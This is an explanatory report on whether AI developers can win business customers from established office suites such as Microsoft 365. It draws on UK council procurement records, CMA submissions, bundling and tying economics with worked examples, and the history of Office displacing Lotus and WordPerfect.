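# AI developers and established software platforms: competition for the business software market

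## Office software, AI assistants and who chooses them

AI developers and office software companies now compete for the same customers, the businesses and public bodies that buy software for their staff to write, calculate, meet and send email. Microsoft and Google own the best-known office programs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell AI products that do some of the same work. A better AI model may not be enough to win these customers, because the people who use a program in a large organisation seldom choose it.

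### Suites, assistants and agents

An office suite is a package of word processor, spreadsheet, presentation, email and related programs sold together. Microsoft's is Microsoft 365, which grew out of Microsoft Office, and Google's is Google Workspace. The package now includes much more than document programs. *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), an invitation to comment from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, along with OneDrive and SharePoint, which store files, and Teams, which handles meetings and chat. Smaller suites include Zoho Workplace, LibreOffice, WPS Office and Apple's iWork, which Microsoft (2026) named as competitors after Google Workspace in its reply to the regulator.

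The regulator is also examining Windows, Microsoft's server and database products, and the security programs that check who is signing in and from which machine. Together these are best thought of as an established platform, meaning software that an organisation already runs on and that other products must work with. Microsoft rejects the idea of a single ecosystem. It counts five distinct products and says that many organisations use different suppliers for them. How closely these products are tied together for a given customer matters because it is much easier to compete with a word processor than with the whole platform.

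An assistant is an AI product that answers requests in conversation or inside another program. A user might ask it to summarise a long email thread. An agent uses software itself to carry out a task with many steps. It might collect last quarter's figures from a dozen spreadsheets, build the slides and send them to the finance team for approval. Microsoft's assistant is Copilot and Google's is Gemini.

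OpenAI and Anthropic are AI developers, meaning that their main business is building and selling models. Google builds the Gemini models and owns an office suite that uses them. Microsoft also owns an office suite and trains some models of its own, but Copilot has run largely on models that Microsoft buys from OpenAI and, since 2025, from Anthropic.

### How a large organisation buys software

Much of the visible evidence on how organisations choose office software and AI assistants comes from British public bodies, which publish many of their purchasing decisions. Private companies seldom publish their contracts and may bargain differently. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from companies and researchers who wrote to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about Microsoft. Most of them wanted a particular result, and their accounts need to be read with that in mind. The CMA's *Proposed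 decision* (2026), issued in October, would designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to impose rules on its conduct. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

The person who holds the budget for office software is usually not the person who uses it. *Microsoft Licensing* (2026) records that one council's cabinet, its group of leading councillors, approved a larger Microsoft licence in June 2026 and left the contract to the chief digital officer, who had to consult the chief finance officer and the officer responsible for the legality of the council's decisions. Vale of Glamorgan Council's *Microsoft Enterprise Agreement for Office 365* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with a head of digital, finance staff, an outside procurement partner and a cabinet that makes the decision. In education, users are even further from whoever negotiates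 the contract. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, manages a Microsoft agreement for the whole sector together with a purchasing consortium. Buyers like these care about price, continuity and risk. They learn second-hand about differences in quality that users notice every day, through complaints or reports on trials.

A new supplier then has to pass security and legal review. Reviewers ask where the supplier stores data, whether it trains models on that data, who can read it, who pays if it leaks and how the customer gets it back when the contract ends. For an agent, they also have to settle what it may change without asking and who is responsible for its mistakes. The existing supplier answered many of these questions years ago, so when it releases a new feature, reviewers can often just add to the earlier review.

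Large customers typically buy Microsoft's products under an Enterprise Agreement. In *Anonymous Provider of AI Services* (2026), an unnamed seller of AI tools told the regulator that these agreements typically run for at least three years, and the councils' records support this. One council has its servers, application software, Office programs and email accounts under a single contract with one expiry date (*Renewal of Microsoft Enterprise Agreement 2025-2028*, 2025). Letting such a contract lapse is hardly practical. Another council treated its renewal as urgent because the old agreement ran out on 31 December, and it cited financial penalties and disruption to services as the risks of delay (*Microsoft Enterprise Agreement Renewal*, 2025).

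In these records, Microsoft gives discounts to customers who stay and buy more. It sells its enterprise licences in tiers, and E5 includes more than E3 and is more expensive. The council in *Microsoft Licensing* moved from E3 to E5 on "ramp" pricing over three years. An earlier paper, Vale of Glamorgan Council's *Microsoft Software Licence Proposal*, describes the same kind of discount and says it was available because of the timing of the council's existing contract. In *Microsoft Office 365 Enterprise Subscription Agreement renewal December 2025* (2025), a council took extra discounts for moving to E5 and expected to pay £1.737 million in the first year and £2.062 million in the third, about 19 per cent more.

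Microsoft says that it "must earn its customers' business at every renewal". The best evidence on whether it does comes from an unnamed independent researcher who used freedom-of-information requests to ask 24 English councils how they buy software. According to the *Submission to the CMA Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's Business Software* (2026), 21 of 22 councils had never run a competition open to other platforms. They had only invited resellers to compete to supply Microsoft's licences. Councils added almost all new services, including cloud hosting, data analysis and Copilot, by varying their existing agreement, and none had evaluated a competing AI assistant before adopting Copilot. The researcher's explanation is that there is never a point at which customers choose between Microsoft and a rival.

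That pattern could also mean that councils skipped the competition because they were content with Microsoft. The submission gives its total for 22 of the 24 councils without explaining why it leaves out the other two. But the councils confirmed that they held no value-for-money assessments for the added services, which suggests that nobody compared Microsoft's services with the alternatives.

Some councils do change suppliers. One London borough that compared the market moved to Google Workspace and, by the researcher's figures, pays roughly 4.5 times less per user than Microsoft quoted for a like-for-like service. Two more boroughs moved to Google through a shared service to cut costs. A county council that compared the same two suppliers some years ago kept its existing one because it calculated that switching would cost more than it saved.

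After a company signs a software contract, its administrators still decide which programs staff may install, which features are switched on and which outside services may connect. Microsoft stresses that administrators control Copilot too, and that its marketplace offers thousands of add-ins from other companies, including Google and Anthropic. *Anonymous Provider of AI Services* accepts that outsiders can build add-ons, but argues that these cannot match Copilot in visibility, default selection or the ways administrators can deploy it. Employees can sometimes get round the administrator by opening a chatbot in a browser with a personal account, but the chatbot then has access only to what they paste into it.

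The data an AI product can access in an organisation depends on identity and permission systems. An identity system establishes who is signing in, and permissions determine which mailboxes, folders and meetings that person may open. Microsoft's identity product is Entra ID. Independent companies such as Okta sell alternatives, and Microsoft points out that its suite is one of the main products people use Okta to sign in to.

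A manager might ask an assistant what the company promised a client in March, when the answer is spread across some emails, a draft contract and the record of a meeting. An outside assistant needs a connector, a software link that lets it read or change data held in another company's product. An administrator has to approve the connector and make sure that it does not show the manager files the manager is not allowed to see. Copilot comes from Microsoft, which already runs the mail, the files and, often, the permissions. Microsoft argues that enterprise AI tools are "only as useful as the work context they can access ...". It has an interest in saying so, but the point is hard to dispute for this kind of request, because a weaker model that can read the draft contract will do better than a stronger one that cannot.

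### Bundles, defaults and the cost of leaving

Bundling means selling several products together at one price, whether or not customers can also buy them separately. Tying is stricter, because the seller supplies one product only if the customer also takes another. The two overlap in software. As the CMA notes, the European Commission treated Microsoft's supply of Teams with its suites as tying, and Microsoft responded with binding commitments to offer versions without Teams at a different price.

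Microsoft describes Copilot as an optional paid add-on, a product sold at an extra price on top of a subscription, while the unnamed AI seller describes it as part of a bundle. In June 2026 both descriptions were correct, but they referred to different versions of Copilot. Most enterprise licences included a web-based chat version at no additional cost, while the version that draws on the customer's own emails and meetings required a separate paid licence.

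A default is the product a user gets without making a choice. A new phone plays the maker's ringtone until its owner picks another, and many owners never do. In office software, the default may be the assistant with a button in the toolbar. *Anonymous provider of enterprise software*, a company's submission to the regulator, says that Microsoft's defaults substantially influence which services customers use.

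Switching cost is the money, time and risk of moving from one supplier to another. By the time an organisation thinks of leaving a supplier, it has adapted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to that supplier, according to Marciniak (2026) in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Other people's software choices also make switching harder. A consultant whose client uses PowerPoint, for example, needs the slides to look the same for both of them. The difficulty of switching is also central to the British case, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

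Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing products at the same time, avoids much of the work of switching. A company that keeps Microsoft 365 and also buys Claude doesn't have to move files or retrain Excel users. But it does have to pay for a second subscription, and someone has to justify that to a budget holder whose existing subscription already includes some kind of assistant. This is one reason bundles can keep rivals out.

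### Replacing the suite, selling beside it or supplying it

An AI developer's gains among businesses can affect the owner of an office suite in different ways. One possibility is that the developer replaces the suite altogether. The customer then lets its Microsoft or Google agreement end, moves its documents, mail and calendars elsewhere, and replaces any storage, sign-in and security that came with the old contract. The seller in *Anonymous Provider of AI Services* told the regulator that it would be unrealistic to expect this in the near term, even though AI has made working alternatives possible. That seller was asking for rules on Microsoft, so it had an incentive to describe Microsoft's position as secure. Microsoft, which was arguing against such rules, had the opposite incentive when it wrote that AI is "dramatically lowering the barriers" to building business software.

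Customers have much less to change if an AI developer sells its product alongside the office suite instead of trying to replace it. The organisation renews with Microsoft as before and adds ChatGPT or Claude for some or all of its staff. The developer then competes with Copilot or Gemini for the customer's AI budget, and the suite's owner may lose the sale of an add-on while keeping the underlying subscription. But if staff came to do most of their work through an outside agent and opened Word only to check the result, the suite would be worth less to them, and its owner would find it harder to raise the price.

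An AI developer can also supply its models to the owner of an office suite, who sells them inside its own product under its own name. The developer earns money and its technology reaches many offices, but the suite's owner holds the contract with the customer, sets the price and can send some of the work to another company's model.

An accountant might draft a report in Word, ask Copilot a question that an OpenAI model answers, and check the answer with Claude on a separate subscription. OpenAI earns revenue as Microsoft's supplier, Anthropic earns it from the subscription, and Microsoft keeps its customer. AI developers' revenue can therefore rise steeply even if no organisation gives up its office suite.

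It is unclear whether a lead in models is enough to displace the established platforms, or whether bundles, existing contracts and control of data will let the owner of the office suite win with a product that is no better. Microsoft has faced similar contests in word processors, spreadsheets, browsers and workplace chat, and phones and coding tools offer further comparisons. The cases differ in who chose the product, what it cost to add a rival and how large the gap in quality was. If quality decides such contests, the better product should have won even where the platform owner's version was already installed at no extra charge, whereas the owner should have won those cases if distribution decides.

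## How a bundled product can beat a better one

A firm should buy an outside product only if it is worth more than its price, and if the difference is greater than for the office suite's own product for the same job. Since the firm is keeping the suite anyway, the price of each product is only the extra money the firm would pay for it. The suite's owner can therefore win with a worse product by charging little enough extra for it.

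Suppose a firm values the suite's assistant at $20 per worker a month and an outside assistant at $35, and the outside one costs $25. If the suite's assistant comes with the subscription, the firm already gets $20 of value for no extra money. The outside assistant would add $15 of value for $25, so the firm turns it down. If the suite's owner instead sells its assistant as a $30 add-on, the firm would lose $10 by buying it and gain $10 by buying the outside one, so it buys the better product.

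The suite's owner may have raised the price of the whole suite by $8 to pay for the assistant that comes with it. But a firm that is keeping the suite pays the $8 whichever assistant its staff use, so the increase doesn't affect which one it chooses.

A discount can have the same effect. If the suite costs $40, the add-on $30 and the two together $48, the add-on effectively costs $8, because that is all a customer would save by dropping it. Microsoft's E7 licence, which combines Copilot with the rest of the suite at a discount, may have this effect.

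| How the owner sells the suite's assistant | Extra price | Gain from the suite's assistant | Gain from the outside assistant | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the suite | $0 | $20 | $10 | Suite's |
| Add-on at full price | $30 | –$10 | $10 | Outside |
| Add-on in a discounted package | $8 | $12 | $10 | Suite's |

The outside seller can still win against an included assistant by cutting its price below $15 or by finding workers who need its product more than average. If an analyst would get $60 of value from the outside assistant and $20 from the suite's assistant, the outside one adds $40, and the firm can pay $25 for that analyst without buying it for everyone. The example assumes that people who get the outside assistant stop using the suite's. If they would use the two for different jobs, and having both is worth $48, the outside assistant adds $28 and is worth buying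 at $25.

### Bundling as a way to charge more

Much of the early economic work on bundling left out rival sellers. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) treated bundling as a form of price discrimination, a way to get more money from customers who are willing to pay more. It built on an example by the economist George Stigler, which Kobayashi (2005) works through with numbers in *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*

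Two television stations want two films. One would pay $55 for the first film and $45 for the second, and the other would pay $40 and $60. A seller who sets one price for each film does best by charging $40 and $45, which leads both stations to buy both films and brings in $170. But each station would pay $100 for the pair, so a seller who offers only the pair takes in $200. The bundle earns more because the stations value the pair equally, even though they prefer different films.

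Adams and Yellen added production costs and two more customers, each of whom would pay $90 for one product and only $10 for the other. If the products cost $30 and $20 to make, the seller earns $140 by selling them separately, $200 by selling only the pair, and $230 by offering the pair for $100 and either product alone for $90. Selling only the pair is wasteful because two customers each get a product that is worth $10 to them but cost $20 or $30 to make. Ordinary software involves much less of this waste because an extra copy costs almost nothing.

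It isn't clear that film distributors bundled for this reason. Kobayashi describes work by Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein, who found that distributors charged different prices for the same blocks of films in different places, and broke up the blocks more often in towns with a single station, where price discrimination should have made bundling most useful.

### Why a monopolist might gain nothing by tying

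American courts worried instead that a monopolist could use tying to take over a second market. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Richard Posner and Robert Bork, replied that this would earn the monopolist no extra profit. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) gives their argument in algebra, but it is easy to follow with numbers.

Suppose an office suite is worth $40 a month to every worker and costs $5 to supply, so its owner earns $35 by selling it for $40. An assistant is worth $30, and many companies sell identical ones at their cost of $20. If the owner sells the suite only with its own assistant, customers will pay at most $60 for the pair, because they can get an assistant elsewhere for $20. The pair costs $25 to supply, so the owner still earns $35.

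Posner made the same point about products that people use together. In his example, a customer will pay at most $1 for a computation that needs a second of computer time and ten punch cards. The computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. If the owner instead required the customer to buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards would cost $1 and the owner would have to give the computer time away.

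The argument holds only under conditions like those in the suite example. Every customer values the suite equally, so the owner already collects everything they would pay for it. No competitor threatens the suite. The companies that sell assistants have the same cost per customer however few customers they have, so losing sales never forces them out of the market. This last condition fits AI developers poorly, because they spend heavily on a model before they sell anything.

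### When tying drives out a better rival

Whinston showed what can happen when the rival has fixed costs, which do not fall when it loses customers. *Antitrust Analysis of Tying Arrangements* (Choi 2004) gives a simple version of the model. Suppose the suite is the same as before, but its owner's assistant costs $20 to run and one rival can supply an equally good assistant at a cost of $12. If the owner sells the two products separately, the rival wins the market for assistants by charging just under $20. The rival earns almost $8 per worker towards its fixed costs, and the owner earns $35 on the suite.

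If the owner sells the suite and assistant only as a pair, the rival can cut its price to as low as $12, which would leave a customer with $18 of value and no suite. The pair is worth $70, so the owner can match that by charging $52. The rival then sells nothing, although it has lower costs. The owner's profit falls to $27, $8 less than it earned without tying. If the rival gives up, the owner can charge $70 for the pair and earn $45.

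Tying therefore costs the owner money for as long as the rival stays, and pays off only if the rival leaves or never enters. The owner would accept a loss of up to $35 per customer on the assistant, because losing a customer for the pair also means losing the $35 it makes on the suite.

A rival may wait if it expects the owner to stop tying its products. In Whinston's basic model, the owner has to commit to tying in advance, for example by designing the products so that it cannot easily separate them. This model fits an assistant built into the suite better than one sold with it in a package, because a product's design is usually harder to change than a contract or a price list.

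Tying works badly if many of the people who want an assistant don't want the suite. If an assistant is useless without the suite, the suite's owner also has no reason to use tying to exclude rivals, because it can charge more for the suite whenever somebody makes a better assistant. But people do use assistants in a browser without an office suite. Whinston found that exclusion can be profitable when the tied product has other uses, or when customers have an inferior substitute for the monopolist's main product.

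Products that people use with each other, such as chat programs, have network effects, meaning that a product is worth more to each user if others use it too. Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2025) showed in *Tying with Network Effects* that, with network effects, tying can defeat a better rival without any commitment, and can be profitable even if the rival stays in business.

To put numbers on their two-customer example, suppose one customer values the suite at $55 and the other at $30. The owner sells it to both for $30. Each customer values the rival's chat program at $25 and the owner's at $20, and values either program at $10 more if both customers use it. If the owner sells the products separately, both customers choose the rival's chat program.

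The owner then offers the suite and its chat program only as a pair, for $31. The keener customer gains $44 by buying the pair, even if nobody else uses the owner's chat program, and would gain at most $35 from the rival's program, even if it were free. Once the keener customer has bought the pair, the other customer gains $29 by doing the same, compared with $25 from using the rival's program alone for free. Both end up with the worse chat program, and the owner takes in $62 instead of $60.

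Choi and colleagues apply their model to Microsoft Teams. They also find that the effect holds even if some customers use both products, as long as others use only one. The model probably fits AI assistants less well than Teams, since a worker can get most of the benefit of an assistant even if no colleague uses it.

### Protecting the original monopoly

In the models so far, nobody can compete with the suite itself. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, considered a company that ties because it fears losing its main business. A rival might first sell a product that works alongside the monopolist's main product, and later one that replaces it. Tying deprives the rival of the early sales that would have helped fund the replacement.

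Suppose a developer would have to spend a total of $100 million on an assistant and, later, a suite of its own. It expects to earn $60 million from the assistant at first and another $60 million once it has both, for a profit of $20 million. If the established suite's owner ties its own assistant to the suite and takes the early sales, the developer can expect only the later $60 million. That is less than the $100 million it would spend, so it never starts. Network effects can hurt a rival in a similar way even without a large entry cost, because a rival with few early users has less to offer later users.

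The owner may be willing to lose money on the assistant for some time because it is protecting the profit it makes on the suite. An investigator who looked only at whether the assistant made money would miss the reason for the tie. Waldman has written that the model "in some sense formalizes" the US Justice Department's argument about Microsoft and the browser company Netscape.

The threat has to be plausible, though. A specialised drafting tool is unlikely ever to replace email, files and spreadsheets. A general assistant that people use to find, write and edit their documents is a more credible future rival to the suite, so the suite's owner has more reason to worry about it.

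### Bundling two products against a rival with one

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) studies a company that has market power in two products and faces a rival that makes only one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 customers and two programs, and the most a customer would pay for each program is between $0 and $100. These amounts are spread evenly over that range, and what a customer would pay for one program is unrelated to what they would pay for the other. Copies cost nothing to make.

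In Nalebuff's model, the established company has to set its prices first and can't change them afterwards. If it sells its two programs separately, its best price is $50 each. Half the customers buy each program, and the company takes in $50,000 in total. A rival with an exact copy of one program could then charge slightly less than $50 and earn almost $25,000.

Suppose the established company sells its two programs only as a pair, for $80. Before any rival appears, 680 customers buy the pair, bringing in $54,400. A rival that copies one program can attract only customers who want that program and care little about the other. Its best price is about $29, which earns it about $10,500. If making the copy costs $15,000, the rival would enter a market where the programs were sold separately, but it stays out when they are sold only as a pair.

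The seller doesn't need to commit to bundling here, because the pair earns more than the separate programs even before a rival appears. That extra $4,400 is also small compared with the revenue a rival could have taken, which is Nalebuff's point about price discrimination and entry. In an earlier paper, *Competing Against Bundles* (2000), Nalebuff found that when customers use products together, the bundler's advantage over sellers of single products grows with the number of products. He offered this as one reason for Microsoft Office's success.

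Keeping out this rival may not be bad for customers, because it sells a copy of an existing program for almost the same monopoly price. Kobayashi reports Timothy Brennan's finding that, in this model, customers and sellers taken together usually do better with the bundle. The result might be different if the rival had a much better program, or if its presence pushed both companies to improve.

### Large bundles of things that cost nothing to copy

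*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) examined bundles of hundreds or thousands of digital products. It is hard to guess what one person will pay for a single article or software feature, but easier to guess what they will pay for a large collection, because the things they don't want tend to balance the things they want very much.

If 100 features are each worth anything from nothing to $1 a month to a given worker, a seller who charges for them separately would set the price of each at 50 cents. Each worker would buy about half of them and pay about $25. Most workers would value the whole collection at close to $50. If the seller offered it as a bundle for $45, about 96 per cent of workers would buy it, and the seller would take in about $43 per worker. This assumes that people's values for different features are unrelated. If some workers value all software highly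 and others value none of it, their totals will differ much more and the seller will gain less from a single bundle.

An office suite's owner can have good reason to keep adding features even when no rival is in sight, because with each addition, an outsider's separate version would add less value for the suite's existing customers.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson's result depends on copies being very cheap. They calculated that if customers value each feature at up to $1, a very large bundle becomes less profitable than separate sales once each feature costs 41 cents per customer to supply. For a bundle of two features, the limit is 14 cents. If 99 per cent of customers have no use for each feature and the rest value it at up to $1, the limit is less than half a cent.

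### The case for bundling

Bundling is also common among companies with no monopoly to protect. Shops sell shoes in pairs, and newspapers include a sports section that many readers throw away. Salinger (2023) argues in *Product Offering Complexity* that companies often bundle because each separate offer costs money to design, price, sell and support. Ten products can be sold in 1,023 combinations, and no company would want to offer them all. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, funded the paper. Salinger's model still allows for cases where a company ties products together to keep out a more efficient rival.

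Customers save money too. If a firm spends $60,000 on the legal and security review of a new supplier and buys for 1,000 workers for a year, the review adds $5 per worker a month to the price. For 100 workers it adds $50, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a better assistant. Buying the assistant under a contract with an existing supplier avoids most of this cost, but it also gives that supplier an advantage unrelated to the quality of its product.

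Integration can make the product itself better, since the suite's assistant can already read the firm's email and files. In the buyer's rule, this benefit is part of the $20 the firm gets from the suite's assistant. The suite's owner can also influence the $35 by making it easier or harder for an outside assistant to connect.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) suggests that AI agents using shared protocols could make outside products much easier to integrate. Connecting 20 products directly to one another takes 190 links, but connecting each to a shared protocol takes only 20. This is still a conjecture from two founders of a company that builds such systems, and they acknowledge that checking the agents' work could use up the savings.

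A bundle can also be cheaper than its parts for a reason that Kobayashi traces to the nineteenth-century economist Cournot. Suppose two monopolists sell products that are useful only together and cost nothing to supply, and the number of buyers is 90 minus the combined price in dollars. Each company would charge $30 because it ignores how raising its own price reduces the other's sales. A single seller would charge $45 for the pair instead of $60, sell 45 pairs instead of 30, and earn more than the two companies did together. The argument is weaker when several companies already compete to supply one of the products, since competition would keep that price down anyway.

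These benefits are hard to weigh against the loss of a competitor. Kobayashi complained that most models of exclusion left out the savings from bundling and that few economists had tested the models against data. An investigator can compare a discount with the savings it is supposed to reflect. In the earlier example, the firm got $22 off per worker each month for buying the suite and assistant together. It's hard to believe that one contract instead of two saves that much. The rest of the discount would need another explanation, which could be price discrimination or exclusion.

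### When each request costs money

An extra copy of a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing to supply, even if its user has it open all day. An AI assistant needs computing power for every request, so its cost depends on how much people use it. The workers who like the assistant most cost the most to supply, while a worker who never opens it costs almost nothing. In Bakos and Brynjolfsson's model, by contrast, the seller pays for every copy whether or not anyone wants it.

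Suppose, using invented figures, that answering a question costs the supplier 1 cent and a long agent task costs 25 cents. A worker who asks 100 questions a month costs $1, and one who gives an agent 400 tasks costs $100. If 100 people in a firm of 1,000 are heavy users like the second, and the rest are like the first, the total is $10,900 a month, or about $11 per worker, and the heavy users account for 92 per cent of it. If the suite's owner earns $35 per worker before paying for AI, it can cover this average cost. But each heavy user costs nearly as much as the owner earns on three workers, and more people may become heavy users if they pay nothing extra.

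People who aren't charged also have little reason to limit their use. They might give the agent a task that is worth 5 cents to them but costs the supplier 25 cents. The same waste occurs in Adams and Yellen's example, where customers received products they valued at less than the cost of making them.

The suite's owner can respond by limiting use, supplying a weaker model or charging for heavy use, and Microsoft already bills some AI work by usage. Each of these gives an outside seller a better chance. Suppose an analyst would get $90 of value a month from unlimited use of the suite's assistant, and $140 from an outside assistant that costs $110. If the suite includes unlimited use, the outside assistant adds only $50 of value, so it isn't worth $110. If the owner limits the included assistant so that it is worth only $20, the outside one adds $120 and is worth buying.

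The outside seller also pays for computing, and a flat subscription exposes it to the same heavy users. Its costs may still be lower if the suite's owner buys its models from another company and pays that company's profit margin on top of the computing. But the suite's owner has other income, so it may choose to lose money on AI for some time if it thinks the suite itself is at risk.

Cheaper computing would make it easier to include an assistant in the suite again. But the cost per worker might not fall if people used the savings to give agents longer and harder tasks. The suite's owner could then include ordinary questions and short summaries at no extra charge while still charging for long agent tasks. An outside seller would find it hard to charge for the simple work but could still compete on price and quality for the long tasks.

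## Microsoft Office against Lotus and WordPerfect

In the late 1980s, Microsoft was the challenger in office software. Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet on IBM-compatible PCs, and WordPerfect was the leading word processor. Ten years later both had lost to Microsoft's Excel and Word, and no company has displaced Microsoft as the leader in office software since.

Microsoft was early with programs for Windows, reviewers preferred them, it sold them as a suite, and it owned Windows. These advantages overlapped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed, but they didn't all start at the same time, which rules out some explanations.

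### The fall in market share

Lotus and WordPerfect became leaders on DOS, an operating system in which users typed commands rather than clicking on icons with a mouse, as they could in Windows. DOS programs still brought in most of the revenue in 1991, according to *Ain't it “suite”?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018), an economic study of the office software market in the 1990s. WordPerfect was an independent company until Novell bought it in 1994, along with Borland's Quattro Pro spreadsheet. Novell sold WordPerfect to Corel in 1996.

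| Date | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Spreadsheets, by revenue | Lotus 66%, Microsoft 19%, Borland 11% |
| 1991 | Word processors, by revenue | WordPerfect 48%, Microsoft 23%, Lotus 8% |
| End of 1994 | Word processors, including DOS copies already in use | WordPerfect about 36% |
| 1995, before Windows 95 | Word processors for Windows | WordPerfect about 15% |
| 1995, before Windows 95 | Office suites for Windows | WordPerfect under 5% |
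| 1998 | Office suites for Windows, by copies sold | Microsoft about 84% |

The figures for 1994 and 1995 come from *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2012), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Utah in a lawsuit over WordPerfect's decline. The 1998 figure is an inference from Gandal and colleagues' data. The highest annual sales of any product were 32.7 million copies, almost certainly of Microsoft Office in 1998, when customers bought 38.8 million suites. The rows measure different things, so they show the direction of the change more reliably than its exact size.

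### Late for Windows

Microsoft released Excel for the Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in late 1987, when few PCs ran Windows. The gamble succeeded after Windows 3.0 came out in May 1990. WordPerfect took another 18 months to release a version for it. Bill Gates had tried to persuade Pete Peterson, one of WordPerfect's principals, to write software for Windows, but according to testimony at the trial, Peterson didn't want to make anything that would "put another penny in Bill Gates' pocket".

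Lotus made different mistakes. Liebowitz and Margolis (1999) write in *Major Markets*, a chapter of their book *Winners, Losers and Microsoft*, that Lotus kept working on several DOS versions of 1-2-3 at once and backed OS/2, an operating system that failed. Its first Windows version was mostly a translation of a DOS program. Lotus had also neglected the Macintosh, where Microsoft had learned to write programs for a mouse and icons.

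Customers who moved from DOS to Windows needed a new word processor, even if they stayed with WordPerfect. According to an internal Novell memorandum of April 1995, only 30 per cent of WordPerfect's DOS users stayed with it when they moved to Windows.

Releasing a Windows product early did not guarantee success, though. The first word processor for Windows was Ami, from a small company, Samna. Lotus bought Samna in 1991, but Ami never came close to overtaking Word. Lotus's late move to Windows also does not explain all of its decline, since 1-2-3 began to slip in *PC World*'s reader rankings in 1988, two years before Windows 3.0.

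### Better reviews

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that Excel won because it was better. They counted how often each spreadsheet won a comparison or was named the best in magazine reviews. Over ten years, Excel won most often and 1-2-3 won once. In 1987 *PC Magazine* wrote that Excel "makes 1-2-3 look like a rough draft". Both programs had list prices of around $500, and Lotus didn't significantly undercut Excel until 1996, so price doesn't explain why customers left Lotus.

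Reviewers may have liked Excel partly because they had powerful computers. In a 1988 test by *Personal Computing*, Excel scored 1.3 for performance while its competitors averaged about 7, yet it came first for practicality. Excel's main drawback, its poor performance, mattered less as ordinary PCs became faster.

The change still took about five years. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers knew software companies often overtook one another, and waited for Lotus to catch up in its next version. It took two disappointing generations of 1-2-3 to convince them that Lotus wouldn't. An AI developer with a better model may face the same delay if customers expect their existing supplier to offer a similar one within a year.

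Better products had failed to displace 1-2-3 before, which weakens this explanation. In 1986 *PC Magazine* wrote that SuperCalc 4 would replace 1-2-3 if "market dominance were based on rational criteria", although other reviewers disagreed. Borland's spreadsheet Quattro got better reviews than 1-2-3 from 1988 and was cheaper at first. By 1995 it had narrowed Lotus's lead in copies sold from about 7:1 to 2:1, but it never overtook 1-2-3. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone leaving 1-2-3 had more reason to choose Excel, the best product, than Quattro, the second best. That is plausible, but Excel was also the first spreadsheet for Windows, so the effect of quality on its success can't be separated from the effect of the new platform.

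Evidence from other markets gives some support to the argument about quality. According to the Independent Institute, which published the book, Liebowitz and Margolis found that Microsoft, despite owning Windows, lost in financial software and online services, where its products were worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products* reports a study of 19 technology markets that reached a similar conclusion. That study also measured quality by reviews, and reviewers may value different things from the people who buy for a large company.

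### Selling the programs together

Suites arrived too late to have started the leaders' decline. In 1992, Excel had already passed 1-2-3 in *PC World*'s reader rankings, but suites made up only 7 per cent of the word processors, spreadsheets and suites sold for Windows, according to Gandal and colleagues' count of licences. The suites' share then rose to 41 per cent in 1994, 81 per cent in 1996 and 90 per cent in 1998.

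Gandal and colleagues used seven years of prices, sales and review scores to estimate how Microsoft's suite affected competition. Their model assumes that each buyer picks the option whose value most exceeds its price, whether that is one program, two programs from different companies, a suite or nothing. They then simulated the 1995 market with and without the suite, assuming that Lotus sold only a spreadsheet and WordPerfect only a word processor.

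In the simulation without the suite, Word reaches 14 per cent of potential customers and WordPerfect 7 per cent, while Excel reaches 10 per cent and 1-2-3 6 per cent. Adding the suite cuts the profits of Lotus and WordPerfect by about a third and raises Microsoft's by 79 per cent. On these estimates, Microsoft would have led both markets anyway, but the suite made its lead much larger.

A discount doesn't seem to explain the suite's appeal. In the simulation, Office costs $246, while Word and Excel together would cost $233 if Microsoft sold them only separately. Buyers value the suite at about $23 more than its two main programs because it includes other software, such as PowerPoint, and its parts work together. Unlike a subscriber who gets an assistant at no extra charge, a Word user who also wanted a spreadsheet would pay about $132 more for Office than for Word alone, but only $96 for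 1-2-3.

But these are average prices, and large companies may have paid much less. The columnist John Dvorak wrote in 1993 that Microsoft could sell Windows and Excel together at a site-licence price "that few companies can resist". The estimates are also imprecise. The study has only 62 observations, and neither the effect of price nor the extra value of a suite is statistically significant. Gandal and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other plausible values and found that customers almost always gained from the suite. But the model covers one year at a time, so it can't show what customers lost later if weaker competitors invested less.

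Lotus and WordPerfect also sold suites. Lotus released one for Windows in late 1992 and WordPerfect followed in 1993, but each had to combine programs that different companies had written. In January 1994, about 74 per cent of users had not yet chosen a suite, so the market was open. Office won the comparative reviews that year. When Corel and Lotus gained some ground with new suites in 1996, Microsoft cut the price of Office.

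### Control of Windows

Novell blamed Microsoft's control of Windows for WordPerfect's failure to recover. Programs use interfaces, which are sets of named procedures, to have the operating system do things such as list the files in a folder. In June 1994, Microsoft gave other software companies a test version of Windows 95 and information about interfaces called namespace extensions. Novell wanted to use these extensions so that people could open emails, clip art and files from anywhere on the computer without leaving WordPerfect.

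Microsoft withdrew its support for the extensions that October. Gates wrote in an email that Microsoft should wait for a kind of integration that WordPerfect would find harder to achieve and that "will give Office a real advantage". Novell wrote its own replacement. Its programs for Windows 95 came out in May 1996, nine months after Windows 95 and Microsoft's new version of Office. In its appeal, Novell (2013) argued that Microsoft had encouraged it to rely on the interfaces and then withdrawn them when it was too late for Novell to redesign a competitive product.

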